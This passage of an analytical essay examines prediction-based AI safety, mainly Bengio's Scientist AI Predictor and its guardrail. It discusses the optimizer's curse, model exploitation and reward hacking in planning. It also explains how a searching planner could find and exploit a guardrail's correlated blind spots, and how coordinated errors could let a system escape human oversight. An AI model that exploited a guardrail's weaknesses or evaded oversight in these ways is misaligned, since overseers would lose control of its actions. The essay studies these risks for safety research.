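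Repairing an inconsistency can also damage a good answer. Suppose a model gives a bridge a 0.9 chance of surviving a flood and a 0.5 chance of not surviving it. Lowering both equally until they sum to 1 gives 0.7 and 0.3. If 0.9 was right, this improves the second answer but makes the first worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls this "stealing" strength from one forecast for another, and argues that a repair should also use the evidence and reasoning behind each number. If the 0.9 came from an engineer's calculation, that would be a reason to correct only the 0.5.

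A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150 per cent. Similarly, the two priors for the dam gave failure at 34 metres probabilities of 0.81 and 0.19, and each number belongs to a coherent set of answers. For the Scientist AI, a coherence check can detect some of the gap between the Predictor and the posterior, because the posterior is always coherent, but it can't detect a gap between the posterior and the truth. A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would pass every such check, even if its prior favoured the wrong theory of the dam.

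### Scoring against a stand-in

Another way to score a forecast without an outcome is to compare it with someone else's estimate. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, use the score

score = 1 − (forecast − stand-in)²

A higher score is better. They prove that this score is strictly proper exactly when the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true probability. An ordinary outcome is one such stand-in. If an event has a probability of 0.7, 70 per cent of outcomes are 1 and the rest are 0, so they average 0.7. A panel whose estimates range from 0.6 to 0.8 and also average 0.7 would be a better stand-in, because each estimate is much closer to 0.7 than 0 or 1 is.

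The researchers tested the idea on data from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in geopolitical forecasting, with 426 forecasters and 98 questions. Their stand-in was the crowd's average forecast m, pushed away from one half:

stand-in = m² / [m² + (1 − m)²]

Crowd averages tend to be too close to one half. Squaring the odds moves them further away, turning an average of 0.7 into 0.84. The exponent of 2 had worked best on questions from earlier seasons. Scoring forecasters against these adjusted averages predicted their accuracy on other questions almost as well as scoring them against real outcomes did.

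The same formula turns an average of 0.1 into 0.012. The exponent comes from questions with known outcomes, so nobody can check whether this change is an improvement for a question about an unprecedented catastrophe. If the true probability is 0.1, the stand-in is biased, and a forecaster scores best by reporting about one eighth of the true probability. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that any stand-in built from forecasts will be slightly biased in practice, although a forecaster would have to know the bias to exploit it.

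Ezra Karger and colleagues developed a related method, reciprocal scoring, for questions that may never have a usable answer. Each forecaster predicts the typical forecast of another skilled group. If you expect that group to be well informed and honest, your best guess at its forecast is close to your best guess at the truth. The method can therefore reward effort on questions such as the probability of human extinction this century, where ordinary scoring could never reward a correct forecast of disaster.

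Scoring forecasters against another group's forecasts works less well for someone who knows more than the others. Suppose a virologist has good reason to put the risk of a certain pandemic at 0.3 but expects the other group to say 0.05. The virologist would then expect a better score from reporting 0.05 than 0.3. This problem shrinks if forecasters exchange their evidence first and the others find it convincing. Witkowski and colleagues point out that scores based on other people's reports also allow dishonest equilibria. For example, if everyone expects everyone else to answer zero, zero is the best answer. They describe the evidence on whether this happens in practice as mixed.

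A developer could score an AI model against another model or against human experts. Models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes, and they would then all score highly for agreeing with each other. Scoring against experts ties the target to human judgement, as Christiano's proposal for learning a prior does. That may be the best target available for a question without an outcome, but it rewards a model for matching the experts even where it could have corrected them.

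### Declining to answer

If nobody can check an answer, a system could at least avoid sounding certain when it has no grounds to be. Bengio and colleagues call the property they want epistemic caution. They choose a small number ρ and count a failure in two cases:

- the Predictor's answer is above 1 − ρ/2, but the posterior is below 1 − ρ
- the Predictor's answer is below ρ/2, but the posterior is above ρ

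With ρ at 0.1, the Predictor fails if it assigns a probability above 0.95 to an event whose posterior probability is below 0.9, or a probability below 0.05 to one whose posterior probability is above 0.1. In the version of the dam example where the posterior probability of failure is 0.19, an answer of 0.04 is a failure of caution. An answer of 0.06 is nearly as far off but doesn't count as one, because the definition covers only unwarranted certainty. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of deployment queries on which it fails goes to zero as training continues.

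Bengio explains the purpose in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". It might answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, but with enough data and computation, people could trust it whenever it answered "true" or "false". He considers this guarantee sufficient for safety because a guardrail can block any action that the system has not confidently judged safe.

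As described earlier, the guarantee still allows the Predictor to be overconfident on rare queries after any finite amount of training, and queries about unprecedented events are rare. The definition also compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the world, so a Predictor that confidently repeats a mistake in the posterior still counts as cautious.

The Predictor always returns a number. The surrounding software determines whether to withhold it by comparing the predicted risk of harm from releasing the answer with the risk from withholding it. Suppose these risks are 2 per cent and 1 per cent. The difference in log-odds is ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99), or about 0.70, and the software withholds the answer if this exceeds a chosen threshold. This rule protects people from answers that the Predictor rates as harmful, but it doesn't by itself catch unreliable answers. If the Predictor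 underestimates the harm, the rule lets the answer through.

A single probability also doesn't show how much is known. The Predictor should give 0.5 to heads on a fair coin. It should also give 0.5 to a dam failure if the erosion theory gives 0.9, the load theory gives 0.1 and their weights are equal. More knowledge of the subject would change only the dam answer. A system has to look at the separate theories before averaging them to tell the two cases apart.

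### Preparing for the worst plausible theory

Bengio and other researchers proposed in 2024 that a system they called a Bayesian oracle could use such disagreement as a safety margin. It would take the highest estimate of harm from any theory that remains plausible, rather than average the theories' estimates. This resembles training two causal networks to give the highest and lowest answers that fit the data, except that whether a theory counts depends on its posterior weight.

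A mathematical result supports this idea. Suppose the true theory is among those considered and has a weight of w before any data arrive. Misleading data may lower its weight for a while, but if the true theory generates the data, the probability that its weight ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. So if a system considers every theory with a weight of at least δ × w, the probability that it never leaves out the true one is at least 1 − δ. While the true theory is included, the highest estimate can't be below the true risk. This holds even for queries that the data don't cover, because it depends only on whether the true theory is included.

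In the dam example, the erosion theory has a weight of 1/9 and the load theory 8/9. If the engineers accept a 5 per cent chance of error and assume that the true theory started with a weight of at least 1/9, they must consider every theory with a weight above 0.0056. The erosion theory's weight is well above that, so the system reports a risk of 0.9 instead of the average of 0.19. If the erosion theory is true, 0.9 is the correct risk.

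Such caution has little downside when there are only two theories. In a realistic class, the true theory might take thousands of bits to describe, so its starting weight would be tiny. A threshold low enough to include it would also admit an enormous number of strange theories. Some of these would fit every record but still predict disaster whatever the engineers do tomorrow, even if they do nothing. A higher threshold removes these theories but may also remove the true one. Nobody knows the true theory's starting weight, so a developer can't use the guarantee to choose the threshold.

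Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter had earlier built a similar idea into an idealized agent that plans for the worst among its most probable models of the world. When even its best plan looks too bad, it can hand the decision to a human mentor. They prove that if the true model is among those the agent considers and the agent is pessimistic enough, it is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. It also needs the mentor less and less often. But the agent avoids unprecedented actions even when they would be beneficial. A predictor with the same caution would be least likely to answer the queries that the records don't cover.

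### How far to trust the warning

All these warnings come from a model's own theories or from the spread of several models' answers, so they can fail for the same reason as the answers. Nobody can list every plausible theory of a complicated system, so developers often train several networks and check whether they disagree. The experiment with deleted cyclones tests this method under realistic conditions. The five networks trained without strong cyclones all forecast that Hurricane Lee would weaken at first, whichever starting conditions they used. They agreed too closely to provide a warning, because they shared the same design and the same gap in their training data.

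An alarm for unfamiliar inputs might have done better, but only if it measured the right feature. An alarm based on pressure alone might not have gone off, because the networks had trained on storms with very low pressure outside the tropics. Meteorologists could have chosen a better feature, but it is much less clear which feature would work for a new kind of political crisis.

A good record on ordinary queries doesn't show that a warning works on unusual ones. Forecasters call a model calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.9 happen 90 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's 0.9 forecasts concerns a situation outside its data, and only half of those come true. If the rest are perfectly calibrated, the overall rate is 89.96 per cent. More than half a million 0.9 forecasts would have to resolve before the shortfall equalled one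 standard error. A developer who uses such a mixture to set the threshold for "unknown" would be setting it almost entirely for ordinary queries.

People can measure incoherence before any outcome exists. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit averaged between 0.007 and 0.008 per unit staked, more than three times the figure for the next day. Incoherence may therefore rise on less familiar questions and could serve as a warning, although it was no higher at ten years than at two. The prompts for distant days also differed in other ways, for example by asking the model to assume that the company survived. Nobody can check whether the less coherent answers were also less accurate until those days arrive.

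Even a reliable warning helps only if there is a safe alternative to relying on the answer. In his talk, Bengio advises against taking an action if the system is unsure whether it would do harm. An engineer deciding whether to fill a reservoir to 34 metres for the first time can follow this advice by keeping the water at 30. But if a flood is already pushing the level towards 34 metres, and the only alternative is to open gates that nobody has ever fully opened, the system may be unsure whether either option would do harm, and the engineer still has to choose one.

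## What changes when plans are chosen by the model's predictions

An engineer choosing between two ways of handling a flood can use a world model to predict the outcome of each, then take the one with the better forecast. A planning program can compare thousands of options in the same way. An error that makes a plan look better also makes the program more likely to choose that plan. Errors may therefore be common in the predictions people act on, even if they are rare in the model's predictions overall.

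### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a city uses a world model to estimate how much money each of 1,000 bus timetables would save per year. The timetables would all save the same amount, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 million euros. For a timetable picked at random, the average error is zero. But the city picks the timetable with the highest estimate, and the largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The estimate for the chosen timetable is therefore about 0.32 million euros too high on average. With only three timetables, it would be about 0.08 million euros too high.

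Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and suggested that it may be one reason decision makers distrust analysts' forecasts. In a later correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the average disappointment shrinks as the differences between the options' true values grow. If one timetable really saves a million euros more than the others, it will be chosen because it is better, and its estimate will be almost unbiased.

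The curse gets worse when some plans are unlike anything in the data, because the model's errors about them are larger. Suppose ten of the 1,000 timetables abolish fixed stops, which no city has tried, and the errors for these ten have a standard deviation of 0.5 million euros. All the true savings are still equal. The novel timetables are 1 per cent of the options, but one of them has the highest predicted savings about 95 per cent of the time, and the model overestimates the savings of the chosen timetable by about 0.77 million euros on average. A planner that maximises predicted value therefore tends to choose plans unlike those in the data, even if it was not asked to look for novel ones.

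Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", to correct the estimates. In the simplest case, let s be the standard deviation of the true values and e that of the error in an estimate. Then

expected advantage over the average plan = apparent advantage × s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose the true savings do vary, with s at 0.1 million. A familiar timetable that looks 0.4 million better than average is then probably about 0.2 million better. A novel one that looks 0.8 million better is probably only 0.03 million better, so the city should choose the familiar one. A post with the same title, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate quantities such as s from the whole set of options. But estimating e for timetables without fixed stops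 is much harder, because there are no past forecasts of them to compare with results.

An exact Bayesian posterior already includes this correction. If the true values are distributed as the prior assumes, the plan with the highest posterior average will do as well as predicted on average, however many plans are compared. This is an important advantage of the Scientist AI. The curse can still return if the Predictor differs from the posterior, or if the posterior differs from the truth. For example, if the prior underestimates the danger of sandy layers, a planner looking for dams that can safely hold more water will tend to pick ones with sandy layers.

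### Plans that work only in the model

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions bring the most reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the system has only a fixed set of records, so developers often train a world model on them and let the system practise inside it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a world model that is missing some of a maze's walls. A system that plans with this model may choose a route through a wall. Researchers call this "model exploitation".

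In 2020, Yu and colleagues and Kidambi and colleagues responded by penalising the agent for entering situations in which the model is uncertain. In its simplest form, the agent maximises

predicted reward − λ × estimated uncertainty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also discourages good plans that are merely unfamiliar, so, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out, it gives up some of the generalisation that makes a world model useful.

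*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves how hard it is to rule out exploitation altogether. The paper considers policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Let J(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns in reality, with later rewards counting for less, and let J′(π) be the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and ρ for which

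J(π) > J(ρ) but J′(ρ) > J′(π)

A planner that relies on the model would choose ρ, the worse policy. Suppose policies can vary continuously, for example by taking an action with any probability between 0 and 1, and that the choice of policy matters in reality. Then every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order or predicts the same reward for all of them. The proof is based on small changes of policy. If a change raises J and lowers J′, the model ranks the policies before and after it in the wrong order. The only way to avoid this everywhere is for J and J′ to rise and fall in the same directions, and then they rank all policies alike.

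This theorem counts every reversal, even one between two policies that are almost equal in value, so it does not measure how much a planner would lose. The paper therefore defines a relaxed version of exploitability and derives a horizon (a limit on how far ahead to plan) within which a planner can avoid it. Long plans are riskier because errors add up. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, it gets a 10-step plan right about 90 per cent of the time, but a 100-step plan only 37 per cent of the time.

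Bhamidipaty and colleagues tried to repair models instead of restricting the planner. They trained groups of networks on simulated mazes, with 500 recorded moves for each network. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, the models predicted 87.6 per cent of moves correctly. The researchers then trained the models on 1,600 judgements, in each of which a judge chose the more realistic of two imagined routes. Accuracy rose to 93.2 per cent when the routes started from random cells, and to 97.2 per cent when they started mostly from cells where the networks disagreed. In mazes of 20 by 20 cells, starting mostly from cells where the networks disagreed raised accuracy from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent.

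Disagreement between networks therefore helped identify their errors in these mazes. But the judge was a program with access to the true maze, and the researchers measured accuracy over all moves instead of testing whether a planner could still exploit the model. In a maze with 400 possible moves, 97.2 per cent accuracy leaves about 11 wrong predictions, and a single one that allows a move through a wall can give a planner a false short cut.

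*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a case with little sign of exploitation. Its program plans a short way ahead, acts, observes the result and plans again. On Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum that has to swing itself upright, the predicted and actual rewards differed only slightly in 30 test runs. The paper suggests that this is because the plans are short and replanning compensates for the model's errors. This is encouraging for tasks with frequent feedback, but replanning cannot undo an irreversible first step.

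### Why dangerous errors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues expect a trained Predictor to make errors, but argue that it is very unlikely to make the combination of errors that a catastrophe would require. Their guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much harm releasing each answer would do. Escaping human oversight, for example, would take many answers, and the Predictor would have to underestimate the harm of one after another in a coordinated way. Training does not favor such coordination, because it compares the Predictor's answers with a posterior based on fixed data and ignores what happens after people receive them. This requirement, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, also bars developers from choosing between saved versions of the network by how well they perform in use.

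They turn the argument into a bound. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

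probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

The proof is that although training can move the Predictor between bands, the probability that it is dangerous is at most C × R in every band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

To explain why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. Harming each user takes 100 unsafe replies that get past the guardrail, so the guardrail must make 10,000 errors in total. If one in 100 Predictors in a band makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

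An appendix makes the argument geometrically by treating a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension per query. Suppose the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, and 100 of a million queries matter for a particular harm. On average, those 100 account for 0.01 per cent of the arrow's squared length. By the paper's formula, the probability that they account for 1 per cent or more is below 10^(−7,800).

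Both calculations give such tiny numbers because they treat errors on different queries as unrelated. A network uses the same parameters for many queries, so one fault can affect thousands of answers. If one Predictor in a million has failed to learn that small influences on a person add up, it might misjudge all 10,000 chatbot replies, and about one Predictor in a million would then be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely change the loss.

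The five networks trained without strong cyclones are a real example of errors with a shared cause. Training never rewarded them for underestimating storms, but the gap in their data was enough to make them all do so. The theorem's measure of danger is the posterior's own estimate of harm, so if a gap in the data also makes the posterior wrong, the resulting Predictor may not count as dangerous.

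Nobody can calculate R or C for a real network. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. They also assume that the posterior's own answers would be safe enough behind the guardrail. This has to hold over a long series of answers, since small, acceptable risks can add up to a large one. The theorem does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and the paper leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work.

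### What a search over plans adds

The bound limits the probability that training selects a dangerous Predictor. A planner selects among an existing Predictor's answers, so it can do damage through scattered errors that the bound does not cover.

Suppose a planner considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and a guardrail approves all the safe plans but also wrongly approves one in 1,000 of the dangerous ones. It then approves 990,000 safe plans and ten dangerous ones. A planner that picked an approved plan at random would have about a one in 99,000 chance of picking a dangerous one. But dangerous plans may have better predicted results because they can include harmful steps that safe plans avoid. If those ten have the best predicted results, a planner that picks the most promising approved plan will always choose one of them. This can happen even if the guardrail's errors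 are uncoordinated and training never rewarded them.

Search can find cases that random sampling would almost never produce, as Hakim and Agrawal's search for a second Hurricane Sandy did. A planner that searches for plans with high predicted benefit and low predicted harm can find a model's rare errors in the same way.

The coordination argument is still strong when a harmful plan has to pass many independent checks. If a plan has 20 harmful steps and the guardrail has an independent one in 1,000 chance of missing each, the chance that it misses all of them is 10^(−60), too small for any search to overcome. But if the guardrail misses the first step because of a general blind spot, it will probably miss the others too. The protection therefore depends on how independent the checks are, and running the same query on the same network again does not make them independent.

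Bengio discussed this problem with 80,000 Hours in April 2026. He agreed that a clever goal-seeking system could find and exploit a guardrail's mistakes if developers trained the two separately, and called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless". One of his remedies is for the Predictor to estimate the reliability of each answer, so that the system can reject questions it cannot answer reliably. He also wants the same network to act as both planner and guardrail, so that developers can train the planner to avoid plans in areas where the guardrail is uncertain. He expects this design to give agents the same kind of guarantee as the Predictor, namely an exponentially small chance of achieving a harmful goal that a random network could reach only by extraordinary luck. Wiblin, the interviewer, notes that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice.

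Reliability estimates can help a great deal. In the bus timetable example, suppose the city lowers every estimate by three times its estimated standard deviation. If the model assigns accurately large standard deviations to the ten novel timetables, the city chooses one of them only about 1 per cent of the time, instead of 95 per cent. But if the model assigns one of the ten the small standard deviation of a familiar timetable, the city chooses that one about a quarter of the time. With this adjustment, the search favours plans whose uncertainty the model underestimates.

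Designing the planner and the guardrail together addresses a different danger, that a separate planner might learn from the guardrail's past decisions where it is weak. But the optimizer's curse does not require a planner that learns or has goals. It affects anyone who picks the highest of several forecasts, including an official who asks an honest Predictor about 1,000 policies and adopts the most promising one. The 2026 paper requires the software around the Predictor to make its choices by explicit, audited criteria. This makes hidden goals less likely, but the optimizer's curse remains if the criterion is to choose the plan with the highest forecast.

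### Prediction and human values as targets

Planners also exploit proxies for human values, which is the main reason for wanting a more precise target. Prediction has one clear advantage, which is that there is usually a fact that makes a forecast right or wrong. A dam will either fail or hold when the water reaches 34 metres, even if nobody can yet say which. But two people who agree on every consequence of flooding a valley may still disagree about whether the reservoir is worth it, and philosophers dispute whether any fact would settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues do not take a side in that dispute and claim accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false.

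New data can also correct forecasts more directly. If the city adopts an overrated timetable, its accounts will show that the savings fell short, and developers can train the model on the result. The search helps here by producing data where the model was wrong. More human ratings may not correct a value proxy if the raters keep making the same mistake. In an example from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a person compares a seven-step route through a maze with a three-step route that passes through a wall. The person may choose the short route when asked which is better at the task, but can easily reject it when asked which is more realistic. The difference between forecasts and value proxies is one of degree, though, since people can also discover what they value by living with the results of a decision.

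Errors in a world model and errors in a reward function mislead a planner in very similar ways. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, in which a planner with a correct world model prefers the worse policy because its reward function is wrong. World models are harder to protect in one respect. For any finite list of policies, under mild conditions, some reward function differs from the true one but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The paper finds no such guarantee for imperfect world models.

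The best argument for a real difference between forecasts and value proxies is that forecast errors have a definite size. Because a true saving exists, it makes sense to ask how far an estimate is likely to be from it and to correct the estimate before choosing a plan. With enough informative data, the errors also become smaller. For a value proxy, developers may not be able to say what true value they would measure the error against, and more data of the same kind may not narrow the gap between the proxy and what people want.

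To choose between plans, a planner needs a standard for which results are good as well as forecasts. The city's planner maximised savings, which are a proxy for what residents want from their buses. A guardrail likewise needs a description of harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that describing harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their description can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail, and because the Predictor can allow for several interpretations of it. But a planner that searches for the most promising plans the guardrail approves will also tend to find plans that are harmful in ways the description leaves out.

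The benefit of correcting forecasts also depends on being able to recover from the mistake. A city that tries a new bus timetable can restore the old one within a month and use the disappointing results to improve the model. If the plan is to release a self-spreading organism into the wild, people may learn what it will do only after the release, when correcting the forecast can no longer help them.
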